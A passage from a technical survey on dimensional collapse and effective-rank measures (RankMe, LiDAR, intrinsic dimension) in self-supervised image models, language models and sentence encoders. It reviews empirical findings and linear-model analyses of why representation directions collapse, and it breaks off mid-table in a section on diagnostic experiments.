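*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reported that, across several architectures, training objectives and tasks, models do better on later tasks the closer the decay exponent is to 1. If so, a spectrum can be too flat as well as too steep. Some theory supports this. Arputharaj and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Bartlett and others that linear models with power-law spectra generalise near-optimally in infinite dimensions only if the exponent is 1.

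Later tests do not support the rule for real networks. Using it to choose VICReg's learning rate lost 23.5 points, as the table above shows. Garrido and colleagues attribute such failures to embeddings whose spectra do not follow a power law. Among models with exponents below 1, Arputharaj and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the exponent rose, with rank correlations of −0.54 on CIFAR-100, −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on Places-365, a set of scene photographs. If 1 were the best value, accuracy should have risen. The study also found the fitted exponents unstable, so these results count against the rule but do not establish a better target.

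### Directions that carry no useful signal

*LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) objects that the covariance spectrum is too easy to manipulate. Multiplying every representation by a suitable matrix can flatten the spectrum without adding information, and even a random mapping can have a high effective rank. Many self-supervised losses reward spread-out representations, so a network may fill some directions with arbitrary variation.

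Their measure, LiDAR, gives weight to directions along which different images differ more than views of the same image do. For each image $x$, a program makes several views $\tilde x$ and computes their embeddings $e(\tilde x)$. With $\mu_x$ for the mean over the views of one image and $\mu$ for the overall mean, the variation between images and within images is

$$\Sigma_b = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mu_x - \mu)(\mu_x - \mu)^T\big], \qquad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[(e(\tilde x) - \mu_x)(e(\tilde x) - \mu_x)^T\big] + \delta I ,$$

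where the small constant $\delta$ keeps $\Sigma_w$ invertible. LiDAR is the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2} .$$

Suppose an embedding has two directions, each with a total variance of 1. In the first, 0.9 of the variance lies between images and 0.1 between distorted versions of the same image. In the second, the proportions are reversed. The ordinary effective rank is 2. LiDAR's eigenvalues are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so its value is about 1.07. The second direction mostly reflects the distortions, and it adds little to LiDAR's value.

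Thilak and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that a measure puts in the same order as linear-probe accuracy does, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. A measure with a τ of 0.21 orders about 60% of pairs correctly, and one with a τ of 0.82 orders about 91% correctly. I-JEPA and data2vec, two of the methods in the table, predict the vectors of masked parts of an input.

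| Models | RankMe | RankMe on distorted images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one hyperparameter varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all hyperparameters random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Part of LiDAR's advantage comes from using distorted images, since RankMe also improves when computed on them. For VICReg, the comparison also depends on which vector each metric uses. Thilak and colleagues computed RankMe on the embeddings, as in the original procedure, but computed LiDAR on the representation because it did far worse on the embeddings. With higher-dimensional VICReg embeddings, LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy.

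A metric can have a good rank correlation with accuracy even when the model it ranks highest is far from the best. In the random search, RankMe ordered the I-JEPA models well overall, but the model with the highest RankMe value reached only 53.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the best model. The model with the highest LiDAR value reached 61.2% when LiDAR was computed from the student network and 66.9% when it was computed from the teacher.

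The directions LiDAR counts as useful depend on the distortions used to make the views. If the views differ in colour, LiDAR discounts directions that encode colour, even if a later task is to sort fruit by ripeness. LiDAR values are also hard to compare between methods that make their views differently.

### Results across 260 image models

Arputharaj and colleagues compared the measures more broadly, using 260 published image models, most of them supervised. They computed every measure on the representation and fitted a regularised least-squares classifier to each of six datasets, covering common objects, flowers, food, scenes and satellite images. Then they calculated the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy.

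The most reliable measure was the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud of representations locally. It uses the ratio $\mu_i$ of the distances from point $i$ to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The more dimensions the cloud has, the closer these ratios are to 1, and the estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i} .$$

Intrinsic dimension correlated negatively with accuracy on all six datasets, with coefficients from −0.18 to −0.76. This is compatible with the finding that a higher effective rank is better, because a representation can have both a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank. For example, the curve $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$ has an intrinsic dimension of 1, since a single number $t$ determines each point on it. Its effective rank is 100, because it has equal variance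 in all 100 directions.

The table gives the number of datasets, out of six, on which each measure correlated significantly with accuracy in the expected direction.

| Measure | All 260 models | 32 self-supervised models | 209 supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| RankMe | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 6 | 2 |

RankMe's correlations with accuracy were weak across all models, between 0.09 and 0.46, but within a single architecture family they were often above 0.7, and they were significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. Model width may explain much of this difference, because larger models tend to be more accurate and also tend to have more coordinates, which allows a higher RankMe. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of coordinates, only one of the 24 correlations remained significantly positive, and eight became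 significantly negative. The strong correlations within families are therefore poor evidence that spreading variance more evenly improves a model of fixed width.

The choice of classifier can also produce a correlation with accuracy. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value correlated with least-squares accuracy on four datasets, but most of these correlations vanished with a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) shows with a two-dimensional example how the spectrum can affect a classifier even when the information stays the same. Changing the two variances from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8 raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96. If a noise-free target depends on one direction of variance $\lambda$, a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, leaves a share $1/(1+\lambda)^2$ of the target unexplained when the penalty is 1. The increase in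 effective rank therefore harms a task that depends on the first direction, where this share rises from 13% to 21%, and helps one that depends on the second, where it falls from 69% to 31%.

### A rising effective rank during a decline

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested whether spectral measures detect when an encoder gets worse. The training images came from a simulated particle detector. Apart from random grain, each image depended only on three known numbers, one for the particle's energy and two for the shape of its energy deposit. A regression on the frozen representations could therefore measure how well the encoder captured those numbers at every checkpoint.

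In nine of ten runs with a simplified version of LeJEPA, the regression's accuracy rose, then fell sharply and never returned to its peak. The encoders had lost one combination of the three numbers and kept the others. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Subtracting the mean made little difference, since RankMe still rose after centring in 11 of the 13 declining runs that Kakati examined in detail. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline, and choosing it lowered $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains, by a median of 0.21. LiDAR with ordinary training views did no better.

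The experiment shows that effective rank can rise even as a probe recovers less of the information it could previously read. Kakati notes that a different kind of probe might still recover that information. The experiment does not show how common such declines are, because the encoders were small, the images artificial and the training recipe reduced.

Results from medical imaging also show that rank can be a poor guide to performance across training methods. *Manekko* (2026) compared encoders for three-dimensional scans and found that the one with by far the highest normalised effective rank, 0.83, performed worse than three others on average over 15 datasets. The rank estimates are coarse because they used resamples of only ten scans per dataset. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that the order of encoders by effective rank did not match their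 order by accuracy in detecting disease from brain scans.

### Output token embeddings in 108 language models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied the output token embedding matrix. They trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an open language model. Each had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and was trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They computed effective rank by applying the RankMe formula to the matrix's weights and dividing by the largest possible value, so it describes the matrix and not the hidden states.

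Models with a higher effective rank generally predicted text better, but there were many exceptions. Among models of 28 million parameters with nearly the same loss, the effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Several poor models had a high rank because they had trained on few tokens with large batches. A randomly initialised matrix already has a high effective rank, so a high value can mean that a model has learned little.

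The training settings explain much of the pattern.

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls at first, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | Rises | Rises |
| More training tokens | Rises | Falls |

Training on more data raises both effective rank and model performance, so the two correlate even if neither causes the other. But ending training with a higher learning rate raises the rank and makes the model worse. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing measures like effective rank only between models with matched training settings.

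They also tested the models after training. Neither effective rank nor the original loss reliably predicted the results of fine-tuning on Python code, and how much the models forgot during fine-tuning was largely independent of rank. The main exception was quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Among the smallest models, a lower rank almost always went with a higher loss after quantization. Some of these models had predicted text well before quantization despite a very low rank, so the collapse did harm that ordinary evaluation did not detect. The relationship was inconsistent for models with 75 million parameters.

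Low rank alone is not enough to cause saturation, in which small language models get worse late in training, although earlier studies had blamed it. In the small model Pythia-14M, the loss does rise as the effective rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except for how it arranges its attention step, and saw neither change. Another run, with small batches and less data, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss still did not rise.

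### Sentence encoders that improved as rank fell

An older result from language models shows the opposite relationship. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines five sentence encoders trained contrastively from BERT, a pretrained language model. The standard test compares the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are. Rank here is the number of leading singular values needed to capture most of the spectrum's total energy.

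| Encoder | Rank | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 324 | 76.25 |
| MixCSE | 246 | 77.61 |
| ESimCSE | 246 | 78.26 |
| InfoCSE | 202 | 78.85 |
| PromptBERT | 219 | 78.86 |

The other four started from SimCSE, scored higher and had lower ranks. A single SimCSE run showed the same relationship, but only after the rank peaked. Until then, the rank rose steeply and its correlation with the score was 0.85. Afterwards, the rank fell while the score kept improving, and the correlation was −0.81. Jung and colleagues suggest that training first spreads out BERT's uneven vectors so that cosine similarity works, and then brings sentences with similar meanings back together.

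They also changed the rank directly by adding a term to the loss. Lowering the rank after the peak raised SimCSE's score on development data from 80.9 to 84.0, while raising the rank cut the score to 75.7. In the final test, lowering the rank throughout training brought SimCSE from 76.25 to 78.03, but the other four encoders gained less than 0.3 points each. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation that rank affects the score, although Jung and colleagues offer no theory to explain the effect. Part of the explanation may be that cosine similarity uses every direction in proportion to its variance, so irrelevant directions add noise to the score, whereas a trained linear probe can give them little weight.

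Lower spread can also help in planning. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports that uneven representations improve planning in models that predict how a scene will change. The effective ranks in its runs were between 74 and 111 of 192 dimensions, so the representations were far from collapse.

### A cost for interpretability

A low rank can leave a model's predictions intact and still cause trouble for tools that analyse it. Sparse dictionary learning is one such tool. It tries to explain a network's internal vectors as combinations of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. The usual version is a sparse autoencoder, which computes

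$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d z + b_d ,$$

where $x$ is the internal vector and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Features that never activate are called dead, and they waste memory and computation.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that the vectors that attention steps add to the hidden state have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimension, compared with about 90% for the hidden states and the outputs of the small networks between attention steps. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They used the singular-value formula on centred data and excluded vectors of extreme length, which may be why their hidden states appear to have a much higher effective rank than the nearly one-dimensional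 middle layers that Chakraborty and colleagues measured.

They traced much of the concentration to the output projection, the matrix $W^O$ that combines the results of an attention step's parallel parts, called heads. If $H$ holds the heads' results, the step's output is $HW^O$, and its variance along a unit direction $e$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(HW^O e) = \mathrm{Var}(H\hat v)\,\|v\|^2, \qquad v = W^O e, \quad \hat v = v/\|v\| .$$

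The first factor measures how much the heads' results vary, and the second how strongly the projection scales that variation. The second factor accounted for most of the decline in the weak directions of the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that several heads write into overlapping subspaces.

In Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoders had more dead features where the effective rank was lower. Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but a plausible reason is that random initialisation points the features partly in directions where the data barely vary. Such a feature responds weakly to every input and rarely enters the top $k$, so it rarely receives a gradient that could improve its direction.

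Their remedy changes only the starting weights. They find the leading principal directions of the attention outputs, put them in the columns of a matrix $V$, and project the random initial features onto the subspace that these directions span:

$$W_d \leftarrow W_d V V^T, \qquad W_e = W_d^T .$$

Each row of $W_d$ is one feature. The initialisation almost eliminated dead features in small dictionaries. Many remained in a dictionary of a million features, so Wang and colleagues added SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only weights with nonzero gradients, whereas Adam would keep moving an inactive feature along its old gradients. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% and gave the lowest reconstruction error. The initialisation helps little where the activations are close to full rank.

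### A test for a particular model

The first step in finding out whether a low effective rank is a fault in a given model is to compare it with a model that is as similar as possible. Ideally, the two have the same architecture, width, data, training method and number of steps, and differ only in the suspected setting. Training each with several random seeds shows how much the measures vary by chance.

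The next step is to train probes on several labelled tasks that need different information. For an image model, these might be object class, colour, position and texture. A few hundred labelled examples per task can be enough to reveal a large difference. Tuning the probe's penalty and adding a nearest-neighbour classifier helps keep the result from depending on one classifier's sensitivity to scale. Running the probes at several checkpoints would catch a decline like the one Kakati found.

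The last step tests groups of principal directions. Compute the directions on training data and divide them by variance, for example into the first 5, the next 45, the next 200 and the rest. If the columns of $V_G$ are the directions in one group and $\bar z$ is the mean, the vectors with only that group kept, or with only that group removed, are

$$z_{\text{keep}} = \bar z + V_G V_G^T (z - \bar z), \qquad z_{\text{remove}} = z - V_G V_G^T (z - \bar z) .$$

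Retraining the probe on the changed vectors shows what information they still contain. Applying the original probe to them shows which directions it relied on. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline.

In a language model, one can put the changed vectors back into the network and measure the next-token loss. If $L_{\text{full}}$ is the normal loss, $L_0$ the loss with the vectors set to zero and $L_k$ the loss with the top $k$ directions kept, the recovered share is

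$$\frac{L_0 - L_k}{L_0 - L_{\text{full}}} .$$

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The top 39.1% of directions in the attention outputs were enough to recover over 99% of the loss, while the same recovery required 96.9% of directions in the hidden states. The weaker directions of the attention outputs thus mattered little to the model's predictions.

If removing the low-variance directions barely affects any task, the model makes little use of them, and flattening the spectrum after training is unlikely to help. If removing them hurts performance, the effective rank understated what the representation contains, and rescaling the coordinates may improve a probe. Finding out what the network failed to learn requires the comparison model, because no projection can restore missing information. If the comparison model has a higher effective rank and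 does clearly better on some task, collapse is a plausible cause of the gap, and the next experiment is to raise the rank during training and see whether accuracy on that task improves.

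## Finding the cause in self-supervised training

If a comparison model shows that an encoder has lost useful directions, the right remedy depends on how training lost them. Strong distortions can suppress a direction, stacked layers can learn it too slowly, and a method without negatives can let it decay. Neither the final covariance spectrum nor the rank of the weights distinguishes these causes. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that a direction can vanish even when the inputs and the earlier layer's weights have full rank. For example, if one layer maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, x_2, 0)$ and the next outputs only the third coordinate, both weight matrices have full rank, but the output is always zero.

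### Strong distortions

Jing and colleagues analyse a linear encoder that multiplies each input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so the embedding is $z = Wx$. They train it on the contrastive loss given earlier, without rescaling the embeddings to unit length, and take infinitesimally small gradient steps. Every difference between two embeddings is $W$ times a difference between two inputs, so $W$ factors out of the gradient:

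$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T - \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^T .$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are two views of image $i$. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that the loss assigns to image $j$ as the partner of image $i$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ is the probability of the true partner. The first sum is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and the second is a weighted covariance of the distortions. $X$ has a negative eigenvalue if the distortions outweigh the differences between images along some direction.

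If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is

$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt} ,$$

so the weights along an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue $\xi$ change by a factor of $e^{\xi t}$. Take $X = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, -0.5)$ and let both singular values of $W$ start at 1. At time 4 they are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, which differ by a factor of about 55. If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the variances of the embedding differ by the square of that factor, about 3,000. The effective rank has fallen from 2 to about 1.003.

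Jing and colleagues simulated this with 16-dimensional Gaussian inputs and added noise to eight of the coordinates. When the noise was strong, some singular values of the weight matrix vanished.

### Slow growth in stacked layers

A second mechanism works even when the distortions are weak and every eigenvalue of $X$ is positive. It requires at least two layers. With $z = W_2W_1x$, the weights follow

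$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^TW_2W_1X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2W_1XW_1^T .$$

These equations keep the difference $W_1W_1^T - W_2^TW_2$ constant. As the weights grow, that constant becomes negligible, and the two products become nearly equal. The second layer then responds strongly to the directions in which the first layer's output is strong. Jing and colleagues prove that this alignment occurs when $X$ stays positive definite, the product of the layers never vanishes, and the final singular values are distinct.

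Once the layers are aligned, each singular value of one layer pairs with one of the other:

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,\xi, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,\xi, \qquad \xi = v^TXv ,$$

where $v$ is the input direction that the pair acts on. If both have the same value $s$, then $ds/dt = \xi s^3$, so growth is proportional to the cube of the current value. With $X$ fixed at the identity, $\xi = 1$ and the solution is

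$$\frac{1}{s(t)^2} = \frac{1}{s(0)^2} - 2t .$$

By time 1.5, a singular value that starts at 0.5 has doubled to 1.0, while one that starts at 0.1 is still about 0.10. An input passes through both layers, so the standard deviation of the embedding is proportional to $s^2$ and its variance to $s^4$. The ratio of the two variances has risen from $5^4 = 625$ to about 9,400. Neither direction shrank, and neither had an advantage in the data, so the difference comes entirely from the starting weights.

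In a single layer with the same $X$, both directions would grow by the same factor, so their ratio would not change. With $L$ aligned layers of equal strength, the growth rate is proportional to $s^{2L-1}$, so an initial difference in size matters more in a deeper network. The simulations are consistent with this. In a two-layer network with 16-by-16 weight matrices, the layers aligned and the smallest few singular values stayed far below the rest. Adding layers increased the number of collapsed dimensions, and inserting the nonlinearity ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, gave a similar result.

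### Limits of the linear analysis

Both numerical examples hold $X$ fixed, but in training $X$ changes with the weights because the probabilities $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the embeddings. With $X$ fixed, the larger singular value in the two-layer example reaches infinity at time 2. In practice, the gradient along a direction shrinks once that direction separates the images well, so weaker directions have time to catch up. The second mechanism therefore explains why some directions grow more slowly, but not whether they stay small after long training.

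Real networks also learn directions at different times. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) tracked the embedding eigenvalues of ResNets trained with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. During training, the eigenvalues formed two clusters, those that had already grown and those that had not. A spectrum measured early in training can therefore lack directions that the network would have learned later.

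The SimCLR model that Jing and colleagues trained on ImageNet lost about 30 of its 128 embedding dimensions, but its setup is further from the theory. It used a ResNet-50 encoder with a two-layer nonlinear projector and was trained in batches of 4,096 images with a large learning rate. They did not vary the distortions in these runs, so the spectrum shows that collapse occurred but not which mechanism caused it. They note that in a nonlinear network, whether a distortion counts as strong depends on more than its variance, including on the network's capacity. For example, cropping changes almost every pixel, but a network can learn features that survive it.

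### When collapse is a stable solution

In *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022) dispute the first mechanism, arguing that competition between the data and the distortions cannot by itself cause collapse in the setting Jing and colleagues studied.

Their reason is a cancellation. Let $A$ be the covariance of the undistorted data and $C$ that of the distortions. If a program distorts every view independently, the difference between two images contains the noise of both and has covariance $2A + 2C$. The difference between two views of one image has covariance $2C$. When the weights are small, the loss weights all images nearly equally, so $X$ is proportional to

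$$(2A + 2C) - 2C = 2A ,$$

which has no negative eigenvalues. The simulation by Jing and colleagues fixed the covariance of the differences between images at the identity, however strong the distortions were, which rules out this cancellation. That probably explains much of the disagreement.

Ziyin and colleagues ask more generally whether $W = 0$ is a minimum of the loss. Suppose that the data are Gaussian and that the distortions share the data's principal directions. Close to zero, the loss then splits into one term per direction. With $a$ for the data variance in a direction, $c$ for the distortion variance and $u$ for the squared weight, that term is

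$$L(u) = -b\,u + (a+c)^2u^2 .$$

If $b$ is positive, the loss falls as the weight moves away from zero, and it reaches its minimum at $u = b/\big(2(a+c)^2\big)$. If $b$ is zero or negative, the best weight is zero and the direction collapses. The value of $b$ depends on the loss function:

- For the contrastive loss of Jing and colleagues, $b = a$, so no direction that varies in the data collapses completely.
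- A variant leaves the matching pair out of the denominator, and Ziyin and colleagues identify it with SimCLR's loss. For $N$ images it has $b = a - c/N$, so the distortion variance must be at least $N$ times the data variance to cause collapse.
- Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ subtracts $\gamma$ from $b$, so directions with little data variance can disappear even without distortions.

Even without complete collapse, strong distortions can leave a direction with very little variance. With $b = a = 1$, the squared weight is 0.5 without distortions and $1/242$ with a distortion variance of 10. This reduces the variance of undistorted images' embeddings along the distorted direction by a factor of 121. On a plotted spectrum, this looks like collapse, although the exact rank is unchanged.

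Normalisation makes complete collapse much easier. SimCLR and many other methods rescale each embedding to unit length, and Ziyin and colleagues model this by fixing the average squared length at 1. A direction then competes with the others for the available length. With $\lambda_i = a_i/(a_i + c_i)$ for the contrastive loss and $d$ surviving directions, direction $i$ survives only if

$$\lambda_i + \frac{2}{d} > \bar\lambda ,$$

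where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of $\lambda$ over the survivors. Suppose that there are ten directions and the distortions affect only one. That direction needs a $\lambda$ above about 0.78, so it collapses once its distortion variance exceeds about 29% of its data variance. In simulations with normalised embeddings, Ziyin and colleagues also saw the weakest directions collapse well before the noise was as strong as the data. The first mechanism therefore remains plausible for normalised methods, though for a different reason than in the original derivation.

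To check the theory on real networks, they used SimCLR on CIFAR-10 to train a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then rescaled the larger and smaller singular values of the last layer separately and recomputed the loss. As the distortions grew stronger, the shape of the loss around zero changed much as it does in the linear model. This experiment varied only the last layer of trained networks, so it does not show how training produced the solution in the earlier layers.

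The same work shows that a distortion can help by removing a direction that is irrelevant to the task. Ziyin and colleagues used a task with two input features, only one of which determined the label, and weakened the force that pushes images apart so that collapse would occur easily. Adding noise to the irrelevant feature made that feature collapse and lowered the error, while adding equal noise to both features raised the error.

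### Learning rate as a separate cause

For the basic contrastive loss with a linear encoder, every local minimum has the highest rank that the data and layer sizes allow. Lower-rank solutions are saddle points, from which the loss can still fall. Ziyin and colleagues warn that training can still settle at a saddle point when the learning rate is large and the batches are small.

*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) describes how a large learning rate can cause collapse with losses based on cosine similarity. If all embeddings lie on one line through the origin, every pair has a cosine of 1 or −1. A small sideways movement does not change these cosines to first order, so the gradient is zero and training can stall. Large steps can bring the embeddings to this state because they overshoot when negatives push each other apart, which shifts the mean of all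 embeddings. In the paper's demonstration, the embeddings collapsed onto a line at a learning rate of 1. The learning rate therefore has to be ruled out as the cause before collapse is attributed to the distortions or the architecture.

### Small SimSiam models on large datasets

SimSiam uses a predictor and a stop-gradient instead of negatives. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds in a solvable model that a stop-gradient with a shared projection head permits solutions in which classes stay separate. Training is not guaranteed to reach them, however. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) finds that SimSiam's representations lose many directions when the network is too small for its dataset.

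Several ResNets were each trained on ImageNet for 500,000 gradient steps. ResNet-50 uses bottleneck blocks, which narrow the vector inside each block and then widen it again. This lets them pass wider vectors between blocks than basic blocks do.

| Network | Parameters | Representation coordinates | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, basic blocks | 11.7M | 512 | 30.0% |
| 34 layers, basic blocks | 21.8M | 512 | 16.8% |
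| 50 layers, basic blocks | 31.9M | 512 | 17.5% |
| 26 layers, bottleneck blocks | 16.0M | 2,048 | 61.7% |
| 26 layers, bottleneck blocks, double width | 39.6M | 2,048 | 62.6% |
| 50 layers, bottleneck blocks (ResNet-50) | 25.6M | 2,048 | 68.1% |

Parameter count does not explain these results, because the 16-million-parameter bottleneck network far outperforms the 32-million-parameter basic one. Li and colleagues conclude that width matters more than depth, but doubling the width of the 26-layer network gained only 0.9 points. The successful networks also have a different block type and four times as many representation coordinates, so the comparison does not separate these factors from width.

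They varied the dataset more cleanly by training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at 5% of the data for ResNet-18 and 10% for ResNet-34, then fell with more data. The ResNet-18 trained on 1% showed no collapse. In those trained on 5% or more, roughly the smallest 80 of the 512 singular values fell to zero, and the decline was steeper with more data. On Places365, ResNet-18 also did best with 5% of the images.

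All runs used the same number of gradient steps, so those on 1% of the data repeated each image about 10,000 times and those on the full dataset about 100 times. Dataset size and repetition changed together. An experiment by Li and colleagues on data order suggests that repetition matters. They divided ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on each in turn, discarding it before moving to the next. This kept the total number of steps and images the same but put all the repetitions of each image within one stretch of training.

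| Order of training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes over all images | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| One chunk at a time | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| Chunks first, then repeated passes | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

Training in chunks prevented the collapse in the two smaller networks. ResNet-50 had not collapsed even without chunks, and training in chunks lowered its accuracy because it forgot earlier ones.

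A small network can represent better features than it learns with SimSiam. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to reproduce the representations of a SimSiam ResNet-50, the ResNet-18 reached 58.9% accuracy. The collapse therefore comes from how SimSiam trains small networks, not from a limit on what they can compute. BYOL and MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, reached 47.6% and 53.8% with ResNet-18 and showed no such collapse.

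Li and colleagues attribute this difference to BYOL's slowly averaged teacher, but the learning-rate schedule also differs. BYOL and MoCo-v3 raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs. Adding this warm-up to SimSiam lowered ResNet-18's accuracy slightly, to 28.4%, but more than doubled ResNet-34's, to 35.8%. So ResNet-34's low accuracy without warm-up came partly from its early learning rate, and is weak evidence that depth alone causes collapse.

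The loss does not reveal collapse, because collapsed representations are easier to predict. Across 22 SimSiam models, the validation loss alone explained 6% of the variation in linear-probe accuracy, a measure of collapse alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 95%. High accuracy requires both a low prediction loss and a well-spread spectrum, and a change that improves one can worsen the other.

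### Growth and decay in JEPAs

JEPAs also train without negatives. De Melo Costa and colleagues analyse whether a JEPA escapes from a constant output early in training. They use a linear encoder, a linear predictor and an averaged teacher like BYOL's. Close to zero, and under an assumption that lets the directions evolve separately, the encoder weight $w$ and the teacher weight $v$ along one direction follow

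$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\delta w + \gamma v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \beta(w - v) .$$

The drive $\gamma$ measures how strongly the target increases the encoder weight, and the decay $\delta$ measures how strongly the prediction error shrinks it. The teacher follows the encoder at speed $\beta$. The weights grow if the ratio $\mu = \gamma/\delta$ is above 1 and shrink to zero if it is below 1.

The predictor's scale directly affects this ratio. If the predictor multiplies the encoder's output by $p$, the inputs have unit variance and nothing is masked, then $\gamma = p$, $\delta = p^2$ and $\mu = 1/p$. With $p = 0.5$, the prediction is smaller than the target, so training enlarges the encoder's output, and the teacher's output grows too. With $p = 2$, the prediction is larger than the target, so training shrinks the encoder's output, and both outputs shrink to zero.

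The teacher's speed changes only how fast this happens. For $p = 0.5$, the weights grow at a rate of about 0.18 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.06 when $\beta = 0.1$. The apparent conflict with the role Li and colleagues give BYOL's teacher may arise because the two results cover different periods of training. The linear analysis concerns the escape from zero at the start, while their SimSiam networks lost directions gradually over the whole run. Neither result shows whether the averaged teacher prevents later losses.

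Masking can make some directions grow and others collapse. Suppose that the encoder sees each input coordinate with probability $q$ and that all coordinates have unit variance. For a principal direction of the data with variance $s$, masking multiplies $\mu$ by

$$\frac{s}{(1-q) + qs} .$$

In this example, two input coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, their principal directions have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and the predictor has $p = 0.5$. The table shows $\mu$ for two levels of masking.

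| Share of coordinates visible | $\mu$ for the direction with variance 1.8 | $\mu$ for the direction with variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.20 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 3.10 | 0.48 |

Both directions grow with light masking, but with heavy masking only the variation shared by the two coordinates remains, because a hidden coordinate is hard to predict when it differs from its neighbour. The representation then collapses to one dimension, though its output is not constant.

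De Melo Costa and colleagues therefore use the number of directions with $\mu$ above 1 to estimate how many the encoder can learn. They compared this estimate with the effective rank, computed by the RankMe formula, across 810 runs of linear models. The correlation was about 0.91 on two tabular datasets and 0.62 on a third, where several leading directions had nearly equal variance and mixed with one another.

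As expected, moving from small to large predictor weights when most of the input was visible lowered the average effective rank from 16.3 to 5.9 and the normalised test accuracy from 0.87 to 0.59. The final training loss also fell, from 0.098 to 0.031, so a lower loss again went with a worse representation.

The threshold is less reliable for nonlinear networks. In one group of transformer models trained on tabular data, three quarters of the directions had an initial $\mu$ below 0.55, yet the average effective rank rose from 7.7 to 17.1 during training. On images, $\mu$ measured at initialisation did not distinguish the standard predictor from a modified one that gave better results. For such models, the analysis suggests changing the masking and the predictor's scale, but a computed $\mu$ does not predict which directions will survive.

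### Changing one factor at a time

Changing only one factor in each run can separate these causes. It helps to record the variance along each principal direction throughout training, for both the representation and the embedding. If a method rescales embeddings to unit length, the embedding should be measured before rescaling, because afterwards a slowly growing direction can appear to shrink when others grow faster.

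A good first check is to repeat the run with a lower learning rate and proportionally more steps. If the missing directions appear, the original learning rate was probably too high. If they also appear when the original settings run for longer, the network was learning them slowly and the first measurement came too early.

| Factor to change | What to keep the same | Result that supports this cause |
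|---|---|---|
| Distortion strength, one distortion at a time | Architecture, data and number of steps | Directions return, and a probe reads the formerly distorted property better |
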